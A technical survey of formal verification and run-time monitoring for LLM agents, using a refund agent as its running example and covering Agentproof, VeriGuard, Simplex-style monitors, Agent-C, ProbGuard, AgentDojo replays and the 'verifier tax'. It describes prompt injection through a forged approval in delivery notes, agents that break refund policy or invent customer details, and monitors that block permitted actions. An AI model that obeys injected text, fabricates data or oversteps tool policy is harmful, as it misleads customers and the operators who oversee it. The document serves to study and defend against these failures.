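Some agents follow a workflow graph, in which developers fix the possible steps and the transitions between them in advance. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts this graph from the code of four common agent frameworks and checks every path without running the agent. To find out whether a payment can happen without human review, the program removes all review steps from the graph and tests whether the payment step is still reachable. If it is, the program prints the path. Its basic checks take about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps.

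Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows that they had written themselves to include typical defects. Five had structural defects, such as a step that drafts an email but has no next step, so the email is never sent. Ten had no human review, although some of those may not have needed it. The program found all the planted structural defects, but the experiment does not show how common such defects are in practice. *Lean4Agent* (2026), which presents a rival method, argues that automatic checks of a workflow's structure have become less useful because advanced language models rarely make structural mistakes.

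The result of a graph check holds for the running agent only if the program extracts the graph correctly, the framework follows that graph, and nothing changes it during a run. For LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, the program identifies a human review by the word "human" in the step's name. It would miss a review called "manager approval" and would count an automatic step called "humanise reply" as a review. The graph also contains no amounts, so the check can't detect a payment of €180 after an approval for €120.

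The program can also check rules about the order of steps, and Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 of these. One, labelled "deploy approval", requires an approval after each deployment of new software, so a workflow that gets approval only after deploying satisfies it. If the rule was meant to require approval in advance, the program's proof would be correct but would not show that the workflow meets that requirement.

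Many agents have no such graph. The refund agent runs in a loop, and its language model may call any tool at any step, so a graph of its possible calls would connect every tool to every other and always contain a path that skips the approval. Dantas and colleagues found that 15 of the 38 studies in their survey check an agent before it acts, and that most of these 15 need a finite workflow specified in advance.

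An agent without a fixed workflow can write down a complete plan before it starts. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) describes software that converts the plan into a formal model. A model checker then searches all the model's possible runs for violations of rules written in temporal logic. For the refund agent, the plan might be to look up the order, request approval for €150, pay €150 and email the customer. The check can confirm that the payment comes after the request. It covers a refusal by the approver only if the plan includes that branch. If the agent revises its plan after each tool reply, each new plan needs its own check. The harness also has to make sure that the agent carries out the plan that passed.

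Fang (2026), in *AgentVerify*, models an agent as a state machine in which the language model may choose any available transition. Fang states the problem as proving that every possible trace satisfies a set of rules, and provides 23 rule templates, such as one requiring approval before a high-risk tool call. The experiment, however, only checked recorded traces from 15 invented scenarios. This weaker check can show that a recorded run broke a rule, but it can't prove anything about future runs.

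The method scored 86.7% at detecting violations. A simpler program that checked conditions before and after each action, without temporal logic, scored 80.0%. The difference is one scenario in 15, which Fang reports is not statistically significant. A third method, a small text classifier trained on 200 traces, scored 13.3%. Fang concludes from this score that verifying the neural network directly is intractable, but the classifier is not a verifier, as the paper's list of limitations partly acknowledges. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias.

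### Access rules and information flow

Access rules state who may use which tool or data, and with which arguments. They suit formal proof because each decision depends on a few well-defined values. Fang describes Progent, a system that enforces such rules by allowing or forbidding each tool call based on its arguments. It can block every payment above €100, but a rule that checks one call at a time can't detect whether an earlier payment has already used up an approval.

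Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the rule as a short Python function, along with conditions that the function must meet. The model first lists ambiguities in the user's request, such as whether "large refund" includes exactly €100, and the user or the model itself resolves them. The system then tests the function. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove

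{P} f {Q},

which means that if the conditions P hold before the function f runs, the conditions Q hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and revises its work.

The proof covers only the function. While the agent is working, another language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. Suppose the function refuses a refund above €100 unless the argument "approved" is true. If the model reads a forged approval in the delivery notes and sets "approved" to true, the function allows the €900 refund. The proof is still valid because it doesn't cover whether the arguments match the facts.

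Miculicich and colleagues tested the system with four language models on a benchmark of attacks, including prompt injection. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 50% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the model, and with VeriGuard none did. But attacks also never succeeded when a language model judged each action directly, without any proved function. VeriGuard's advantage was that the agents completed more of their real tasks:

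| Model | Tasks completed with a language model as judge | Tasks completed with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 85.1% |

The proof itself probably did not stop the attacks. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, the attack success rate had already reached zero before they added the proof. On a test of access to hospital databases, where each user's role permits access to only some of the data, VeriGuard decided every case correctly. On a similar test with web tasks, it was right in 95% to 97% of cases, slightly below the 98% of AGrail, a method that uses a language model for its checks. Nearly all of VeriGuard's errors on the web tasks came from blocking permitted actions.

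Information-flow analysis examines whether one piece of data can influence another. The shop might require that the text of a delivery note never influences which account receives a refund. More precisely, any two runs that differ only in the note must send the money to the same account. In ordinary code, an analysis tool can trace each value from where the code reads it to where it uses it. The tool can't trace values through a language model this way, because any word in the model's context may affect any word it writes. A sound analysis must therefore assume that everything the model has read influences everything it writes afterwards.

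The shop can still prove its requirement by taking the choice of account away from the agent. If the payment tool always refunds the account that paid for the order, the note cannot affect where the money goes, though it may still affect whether the agent issues a refund at all. The same strict assumption works badly for email. Once the agent has read a private detail, every later email counts as possibly revealing it, so harmless emails are blocked along with harmful ones. Doshi and colleagues' rule for the calendar agent, which treats information derived from private data as private, has the same problem unless there is a more precise way to decide what counts as derived than looking at the model's whole context.

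### Proofs that language models write

Proofs of software used to be expensive mainly because specialists had to write them. Language models now do part of this work, and they suit it unusually well because a small, well-tested proof checker examines every step, so nobody has to trust the author. If the model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof, so the mistake wastes time but does not produce a false theorem.

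*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) presents a related method, BMC-Agent. A language model infers what each part of a program is supposed to do and writes this as a specification. A bounded model checker then tries all inputs up to a chosen limit and returns one that violates the specification, if any does. With a limit of ten calls to the payment tool, for example, it would cover every sequence up to that length but could miss a fault that first appears at the eleventh call. *Agentic Model Checking* contrasts this with FM-Agent, in which a language model also decides whether the code meets the specification. Users of FM-Agent must therefore trust a model's judgement at that step too.

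Making proofs easier to write would help the shop most where it has a precise rule and ordinary code. A language model could propose the claim about unused approvals, write the proof and revise it whenever the payment tool changes, so a shop that updates its tools every week could repeat the proof every week. Dantas and colleagues note that theorem proving gives the highest assurance of the methods they surveyed but has so far been limited to agents that work through code. If proofs took less work, theorem proving should become practical for more tools, but it still would not cover conversations, because they are not code.

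The specification remains a problem, especially if the same model writes both it and the code. Suppose the payment tool pays again whenever a confirmation is late. A model that infers the specification from this code may conclude that repeated payments are intended, and the proof will then succeed. A specification can also be too weak. Almost any function satisfies the condition "returns either true or false", including one that approves every refund. Miculicich and colleagues accept that their guarantee depends on a person checking that the generated conditions match what the user meant.

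A better prover also doesn't supply a model of the world. It could instantly complete the braking proof for a deceleration of 8 m/s², but someone still has to measure whether the tyres achieve that on a real road. For the refund tool, someone has to confirm that the bank doesn't pay twice when it receives the same instruction twice.

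## Can a run-time monitor keep an unproved agent safe?

The proofs for the brake and the payment tool don't depend on how the controller or the language model chooses actions, because something checks each action before it takes effect. Engineers have built machines on this principle for more than two decades, and researchers have recently built similar monitors for LLM agents. These monitors can enforce precise rules, but it is less clear how much useful work an agent still completes under one.

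### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Normally, a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe runs the machine. A fallback controller performs worse but is simple enough to trust. A run-time monitor switches to the fallback when the machine gets too close to danger.

Engineers first used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). They now also use it for controllers based on deep learning. The fallback can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from hitting the ground, it is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

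If the monitor waits until the machine is in an unsafe state, the fallback may no longer be able to help. Engineers therefore work out the set R of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. In state s, the monitor allows an action a only if

Next(s, a) ⊆ R,

where Next(s, a) contains every state the machine could reach before the next check. Otherwise the fallback takes over. A machine that starts in R then stays in R, because allowed actions lead only to states in R and the fallback never leaves it. This argument assumes nothing about the high-performance controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) accordingly describes the aim as constraining a learned controller's authority, not making the controller verifiable.

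For the brake, the fallback is full braking, and the braking proof supplies R. On a wet road, a car at 20 m/s needs 48 m to stop with 2 m to spare. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, the car travels another 2 m before the next check, so the controller may hold the car's speed only if the gap is at least 50 m. Accelerating at 3 m/s² would bring the car to 20.3 m/s by the next check and raise the required gap to 51.3 m. At a gap of 51 m, the monitor lets the controller hold the car's speed but brakes if the controller tries to accelerate.

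*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the key challenge in designing such a system. The fallback starts too late if R is too large, and it interrupts the controller unnecessarily if R is too small. For example, a monitor that always assumes a wet road would brake at 50 m even on a dry road, where 35 m is enough.

In the original design, the fallback keeps control permanently after taking over. In a car, every false alarm would then end the journey. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to hand control back to the neural controller, and retrained it after it proposed something unsafe. They tried this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

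In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the need to prove the fallback safe in advance by checking it at run time as well. They proved this design safe. In one case study, neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands while steering groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, but there were no collisions.

### A fallback for the refund agent

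Applying the design to an agent raises three questions, which have quite different answers from those for the brake.

| Question | Emergency brake | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is the safe fallback? | Full braking | Make no payment and pass the case to a person |
| Can anyone undo an action? | No | A payment sometimes, until it settles; an email never |
| Can the monitor trust its inputs? | Mostly, because sensor errors have known limits | Only if they come from records that neither the agent nor outsiders can write to |

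The agent's big advantage over a car is that it has no momentum. If the monitor rejects a payment, the money stays where it is. Every safe state is therefore recoverable under the approval rule, so the monitor only has to check the proposed call. This makes the switching rule, the hardest part of the design for a car, almost trivial.

This advantage disappears when stopping is harmful. Suppose the agent exchanges a jacket by cancelling the old order and placing a new one. If the monitor allows the cancellation and then blocks the new order, the customer has no jacket. The monitor would have to check whether the rest of the exchange can go ahead before it allows the cancellation, just as the car has to brake well before the obstacle. Similarly, an agent that stops after issuing a refund but before sending the confirmation email breaks the rule that every refund needs one.

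Passing cases to a person may also leave a customer with a valid claim waiting a long time for the money, and it works only if somebody is available. *GURU* (2026) describes a more capable fallback for engineering tasks, where learned agents do the work, a rules engine checks it, and validated software such as a conventional solver takes over when necessary. The shop could similarly have ordinary code handle simple claims.

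Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, states four conditions under which blocking calls is enough to prevent forbidden effects:

1. Every effect passes through a point where the monitor can hold it back.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the monitor always works from the actual history.
3. The monitor rejects every call that would break the rule, and does so before the call goes out.
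4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor itself, really does stop the call.

If all four conditions hold, no completed trace breaks the rule, by the same induction as for the payment tool. The fourth condition requires a fail-closed monitor, which blocks calls when it crashes or takes too long to respond, instead of letting them through as a fail-open monitor would. Failing closed is usually right for refunds, since a delay does little harm. It is less clearly right for the brake, because unnecessary hard braking on a motorway is also a hazard.

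Ferrando also separates attempted actions from completed ones. Suppose the agent tries to pay a €150 refund before a manager approves it, and the monitor blocks the call. An hour later the manager approves the refund and the agent tries again. If the monitor's rule is "the agent never requests an unapproved payment", the first attempt has broken it permanently, and the monitor may reject this valid payment and every later one. Resetting the monitor after each rejection doesn't solve the problem, because a reset could also erase approvals. The monitor should instead check each call against the payments that went through, and record blocked attempts in a separate log.

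The monitor's inputs need the same care. As Ferrando notes, a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. The approval service can also fail. ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' formula checker from the section on requirements, separates what the environment must supply, such as valid authorisation data, from what the agent must do. This separation makes it possible to distinguish a faulty approval service from an agent that breaks the rules.

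### Rules on single calls and on sequences

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a small language for rules, each made up of a triggering event, a condition and a response. In one example, a financial transaction triggers the rule, which asks the user for confirmation if the amount exceeds a threshold. The system has been used for agents that run code, do household tasks and drive cars. The example is close to the shop's €100 rule but, like Progent's rules, it doesn't take earlier payments into account.

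*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks whole sequences of calls while the model is still writing the next one. Agent-C translates rules such as "authenticate the customer before reading an order" into logical formulas. A solver then tests whether the trace would still satisfy the rules with the new call added. If not, Agent-C makes the model generate something else. It can go back and change a single argument if the model is open-weight, but it has to discard the call and ask for another if the model is closed.

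The rules can also consult the shop's records. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account, but the shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but still tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. In the table below, conformance is how reliably the agent followed the rules for using tools. Utility counts only the tasks that the agent completed without breaking those rules.

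| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Agent-C's design guarantees the 100%, because it blocks every call that breaks an encoded rule. Any lower figure would have meant a bug. The figure also covers only the encoded rules, and not what the agent writes to customers. The rise in utility is more informative because the design doesn't guarantee it, and an agent whose calls keep getting blocked could easily have completed fewer tasks. The gain was largest for a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, whose utility on the retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%.

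Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with other monitors on agents that use open-weight models. Average conformance was 37.8% without a monitor, 73.8% with DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the monitor, and 82.3% with AgentSpec. The figures come from the developers of Agent-C, a rival system, and AgentSpec's result depends on the quality of its rules.

### Predicting violations

Checking only the agent's next call gives too little warning of some violations. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Its monitor estimates how likely the robot is to break this rule later, and intervenes when the risk is too high.

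ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of facts is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often the robot moves from one state to another in recorded runs. In the stove example, the robot went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on, in the kitchen" in 31 of 184 steps, which gives a probability of about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

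A program then computes the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Suppose a refund agent is waiting for an approval, and at each step it waits with probability 0.90, receives the approval with probability 0.08, and pays early with probability 0.02. The probability p that it eventually pays early satisfies

p = 0.02 + 0.90·p, so p = 0.02/0.10 = 20%.

The probability of staying safe is therefore 80%, so a monitor with a threshold of 90% would intervene immediately, even though the risk at each step is only 2%.

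Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini. When the estimated probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, the monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt and let it continue.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
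| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and continue | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strict threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warnings cut unsafe runs by 65% and gave a much better balance between safety and useful work. But the agent can ignore a warning, so this version has no fallback controller and offers no guarantee. With warnings, the agent completed 47.7% of all tasks. Dantas and colleagues give the completion rate as 80.4%, which is relative to the agent without a monitor.

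Wang and colleagues also tried the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. The monitor warned of every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned up to 15.8 seconds ahead, although in three scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. At 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.7 seconds, but the monitor also raised a false alarm on every safe drive, so the earlier warnings don't show that it predicted violations better.

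The probabilities are rough because each model came from 30 recorded runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee of accuracy would take between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks. Such a guarantee would assume that the chosen facts capture everything relevant. If they leave out whether an approval exists, for example, the model does not distinguish agents that have one from agents that don't. Some of the automata in the section on deriving tests had the same problem.

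Prediction matters most where blocking the last action comes too late, as with a stove or a car. The refund agent needs it less, because the monitor can reject the payment. Prediction could still help with the jacket exchange by warning that the agent is about to start something it is unlikely to finish.

### Rules without approvals to check

Many guardrails for agents check one call at a time, so they can miss an attack made up of several calls that each look harmless. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how much rules about sequences of calls would help, by replaying recorded agent sessions through an existing monitor, MonPoly. Its five general rules each require an approval before a type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

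The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents that handle banking, travel, messaging and office work. In the recorded sessions with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 sessions without an attack (29.3%).

The false alarms would make the rules useless for blocking calls. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a successful attack. At these rates, in every 1,000 sessions the monitor would flag about 293 harmless ones and have about a 70% chance of catching the attack, so only about one alarm in 400 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules to select sessions for human review, but at that attack rate almost all the sessions selected would be false alarms.

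The rules performed badly because the records contained no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and sends no further messages, so a rule that forbids payments without an approval flags every payment. In the banking sessions, where payments are part of the normal work, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless sessions. The records also lacked timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to show that MonPoly can check rules such as "the consent must be less than 24 hours old".

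This is a fixable fault of the benchmarks. τ-bench has a simulated customer who answers questions, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded sessions the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many a monitor would catch. A benchmark with both attacks and a simulated customer would be the obvious next step.

Kekatos and colleagues reduced false alarms by using a little of the account's history, replacing the general rule on payments with one that flags a payment only if the recipient is new to the account. In the banking sessions with GPT-4o, the share of harmless sessions flagged fell from 44% to 24%, while the share of successful attacks flagged fell from 79% to 70%. Only 25 of those sessions were harmless, but the pattern held across the other models. Among 700 harmless sessions, the narrower rule removed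 75 false alarms and added none.

The narrower rule depends on a history that is unreliable if outsiders can write into it, and an agent reads a lot of text written by outsiders. Kekatos and colleagues therefore tightened the rule so that a recipient counts as known only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent itself had made. This version withstood all the manipulation they tried. On untampered records, the two versions gave identical results, flagging the same number of attacks and harmless sessions, so a test without an adversary would not have shown that the earlier one was unsound.

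The study replayed old sessions, so it can't show what an agent does after a monitor blocks it. About 30% of the successful attacks never triggered a rule, and another 18% triggered one only at the final harmful call. A monitor that holds calls back could still stop that 18%, but one that only reports calls would be too late.

### Combining several checks

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, an overlapping team (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) put a monitor in control of a running system of simulated military agents that plan medical evacuations and supply convoys. The monitor combines a spatial check on where vehicles and records may go, a temporal check on the order and timing of actions, and a text check for sensitive content in free text.

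A monitor can detect some violations only by combining several checks. An aircraft with a protective medical marking may cross the front line, and an aircraft may carry ammunition, but an aircraft with the marking may not do both. The monitor has to check the aircraft's location, whether it still has the marking, and its cargo notes.

The monitor tries each proposed call on a copy of the simulated world and carries out the call only if the result passes a check. The table gives the results for the evacuation agent on nine attacks and nine harmless tasks.

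| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Any one of the three checks | 7 | 0 |
| Best pair (spatial and text) | 3 | 0 |
| All three, with doubtful cases passed to an operator | 1 | 0 |
| All three, with doubtful cases blocked | 0 | 0 |
| Rules on single calls, in the style of AgentSpec | 6 | 3 |

The convoy agent gave the same numbers, but this adds little evidence because the researchers designed those attacks as copies of the evacuation attacks. They also wrote both the attacks and the rules, which favours the monitor. Zero successes in nine attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to 30%. In 400 randomly varied scenarios for each agent, the monitor again stopped every attack, which lowers the upper limit to 1.8%, but only for variations on the same seven kinds of attack. The comparison with single-call rules is a little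 unfair to AgentSpec, because the researchers wrote their own version with no memory, whereas some of AgentSpec's rules use history.

The study then tested what happens after the monitor refuses an action. A simple planning program that didn't know the rules had to deliver casualty records in 400 simulated missions. Without the monitor, it delivered every record but broke a rule in 77% of missions. With the monitor, it broke no rules and delivered 85% of the records. After a refusal, it found a permitted way to deliver the record in 80.5% of cases. It abandoned a mission only when no permitted destination was reachable, so giving up was correct.

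This planner was ordinary code, written to read the reason for each refusal and respond to it. A test with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, had only 12 episodes per condition. Under attack, the model reached a forbidden state in six episodes without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor also refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode without an attack, so it may have interfered with legitimate work.

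The team's most widely useful finding came from two of its own mistakes. Some tools could produce a restricted effect without passing through the relevant check, and the monitor initially counted approvals without recording who issued them. Both faults violate conditions of Ferrando's proof, which assumes that the monitor covers every route to an effect and that its inputs are true. The researchers fixed the faults and added an automatic test that tries every tool able to place a record. The shop should do the same for every tool that can move money, including those that issue store credit, which people may not think of as a payment.

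### The verifier tax

A monitor can block nearly every bad action and still leave the agent completing few of its tasks. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Verifier Tax*, using the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the monitored version, the model plans a step and proposes an action. The same model, given different instructions, then checks the action against the company's policy. If it rejects the action, the agent gets the reason and tries again.

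In the retail tasks, this check intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both successfully and safely. The monitored agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the "verifier tax".

It is tempting to conclude that blocking unsafe actions prevents agents from finishing their work, but the results without the monitor don't support that:

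| Model and tasks | Completed, no monitor | Completed, with monitor | Completed safely, no monitor | Completed safely, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Without the monitor, the agents almost never completed a task safely. The monitor slightly improved this in three of the four settings and made little difference to how many tasks they completed overall. The agents mostly failed because the tasks were too hard for them. Sah and colleagues emphasise how rarely agents succeeded after a rejection, but across both models, episodes with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with no rejection or other error.

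The monitor also missed many violations. In the retail tasks, most violations by GPT-OSS-20B involved customer details that the model had made up instead of asking for them. A separate program found these violations afterwards in the records. Unsafe completions hardly fell when the monitor was on (from 21.2% to 20.9%), so it must have approved many actions that the program later counted as violations, even though it intercepted 94% by its own measure. Sah and colleagues say that it is hard to establish where an identifier came from with a monitor that only reads text, and they recommend using ordinary code to check whether each identifier appeared in an earlier tool reply.

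Using the same model to act and to check may have made this worse, because a model that invents a postcode may also accept it when checking its own work. *GURU* notes that in nuclear plants, the main concern about shared software failures is a fault in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

On the same benchmark, safe completions rose with Agent-C for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. This result could differ from that of Sah and colleagues because these models are much stronger than those they tested, or because Agent-C uses a solver with access to the shop's records instead of a language model. Both models are more than a year old, and current ones may recover from a rejection even better.

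### How certain are these results?

Dantas and colleagues assessed the evidence for nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine that rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Each claim started at high and lost one level for each weakness, such as relying on a single study or on tests unlike real use. Seven of the nine ended at very low, so the true figures are likely to differ substantially from the reported ones.

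All three claims about run-time monitoring are among the seven:

| Claim as graded | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Run-time enforcement of temporal rules achieves 100% conformance in closed domains | Agent-C and AgentSpec |
| Probabilistic monitoring warns up to 15.84 s ahead without false alarms | ProbGuard |
| Enforcement reduces the rate of safe completion | *The Verifier Tax* |

The grade seems too harsh for the 100% figure, at least for Agent-C. The figure follows from Agent-C's design, so another team should get the same result if it encodes the same rules correctly. The effect on completed tasks is much less certain. The third claim has a more basic problem, because safe completions did not fall when the monitor was on in the study behind that claim.

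Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the verifier tax, but they point to two other benchmarks whose results partly support it. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following all the safety rules, though no monitor was blocking its actions. On the other, an agent designed for safety came much closer than ordinary agents to combining safety with task completion, which suggests that the problem depends on how developers build the agent.

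They also suggest why blocking might harm an agent. A refusal puts the model in a situation that was rare in its training data, where it makes more mistakes, and each mistake may lead to a still less familiar situation. If the model errs with probability ε at each step, the expected number of mistakes over T steps could then grow in proportion to T²·ε instead of T·ε. Nobody has tested this hypothesis on agents, and the small difference between 18.7% and 21.3% gives it little support. A direct test would run one strong model on the same tasks with no monitor, with a language model as the monitor, and with a solver as the monitor.

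## How many test runs support a claim about rare failures?

The shop may tolerate one wrongly paid refund in 100,000 claims, but not one in 100. A search or a simulation can show that the agent sometimes makes this mistake. To find out how often, the shop has to count the mistakes, which takes many runs when they are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An agent that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore produce 300 clean runs less than one time in twenty, so a team that sees 300 clean runs can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for n gives

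n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 475 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 475,000 |

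If the team repairs the agent after a failure, it has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

### Cars and aircraft

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars injure people no more often.

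A larger fleet would cover the 8.8 billion miles sooner. In a mailing-list exchange reproduced in Chambers (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Derek Jones calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would take 14 years, and calls the 400-year figure silly. Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher on software reliability, replies that Kalra and Paddock asked what a manufacturer can show before mass release, and a fleet of 100,000 cars is already a mass release.

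Aircraft software has to meet a far stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. The average time to a failure is then ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

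Removing bugs one by one doesn't avoid the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

They found one exception, a system that receives inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. A flight controller reads about ten inputs a second, so the exception doesn't help there. The refund agent is a better fit, because the shop can run many copies at once. At a minute per conversation, 300,000 runs take about two days on 100 copies, which is expensive but possible. Three billion runs, enough to support "below one in a billion", would take 57 years on the same 100 copies.

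Test runs also add to whatever confidence engineers already have. Suppose the shop's engineers are 90% sure that the payment tool has no fault, and think a fault would let through one forbidden payment in 1,000 runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the probability of a fault falls from 10% to about 0.5%. If the fault would let through only one payment in a million, 3,000 clean runs leave the probability at almost 10%. Strigini and Bev Littlewood similarly argued in 1993 that test flights before an airliner is certified add almost nothing to a claim of one accident in a billion hours. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

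### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock asked for. In data published in September 2026, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58). Three such crashes could occur by chance even if the true average were nearly nine, but nine would still be about 85% below the human figure.

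*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the American road-safety institute IIHS, had a similar result. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, over about 50 million miles. In Austin their rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

Neither source shows that the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. The figure of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. The figure also comes from a national average over all roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

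The miles also come from many software releases, so they describe Waymo's overall record better than they describe its current release. The company approves each release through a separate safety review. Its crash data are strong evidence about injuries, but Waymo collected most of the data after its cars began carrying passengers.

### Getting more from each run

Engineers of physical systems have ways to learn about rare failures from fewer runs. One is importance sampling, in which they simulate dangerous conditions more often than these occur and then correct for it. Each failure counts with the weight

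(real probability of the conditions)/(probability used in the test).

The wet-road collision from the section on automated search has a true rate of 1/20 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,000. If engineers simulate a wet road in half the runs and a lost reading in half the runs, a quarter of the runs end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of (0.05/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.002. With 100 collisions in 400 runs, the estimate is 100 × 0.002/400, or 1 in 2,000, with a margin of error of about 17%. Ordinary random simulation would need about 270,000 runs to be as precise.

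The calculation depends on the real probability of each condition. If the road is actually wet one day in 10, the true collision rate is twice the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error. A search for worst cases can suggest which conditions to simulate more often, but the share of its runs that fail does not estimate how often the system will fail in real use.

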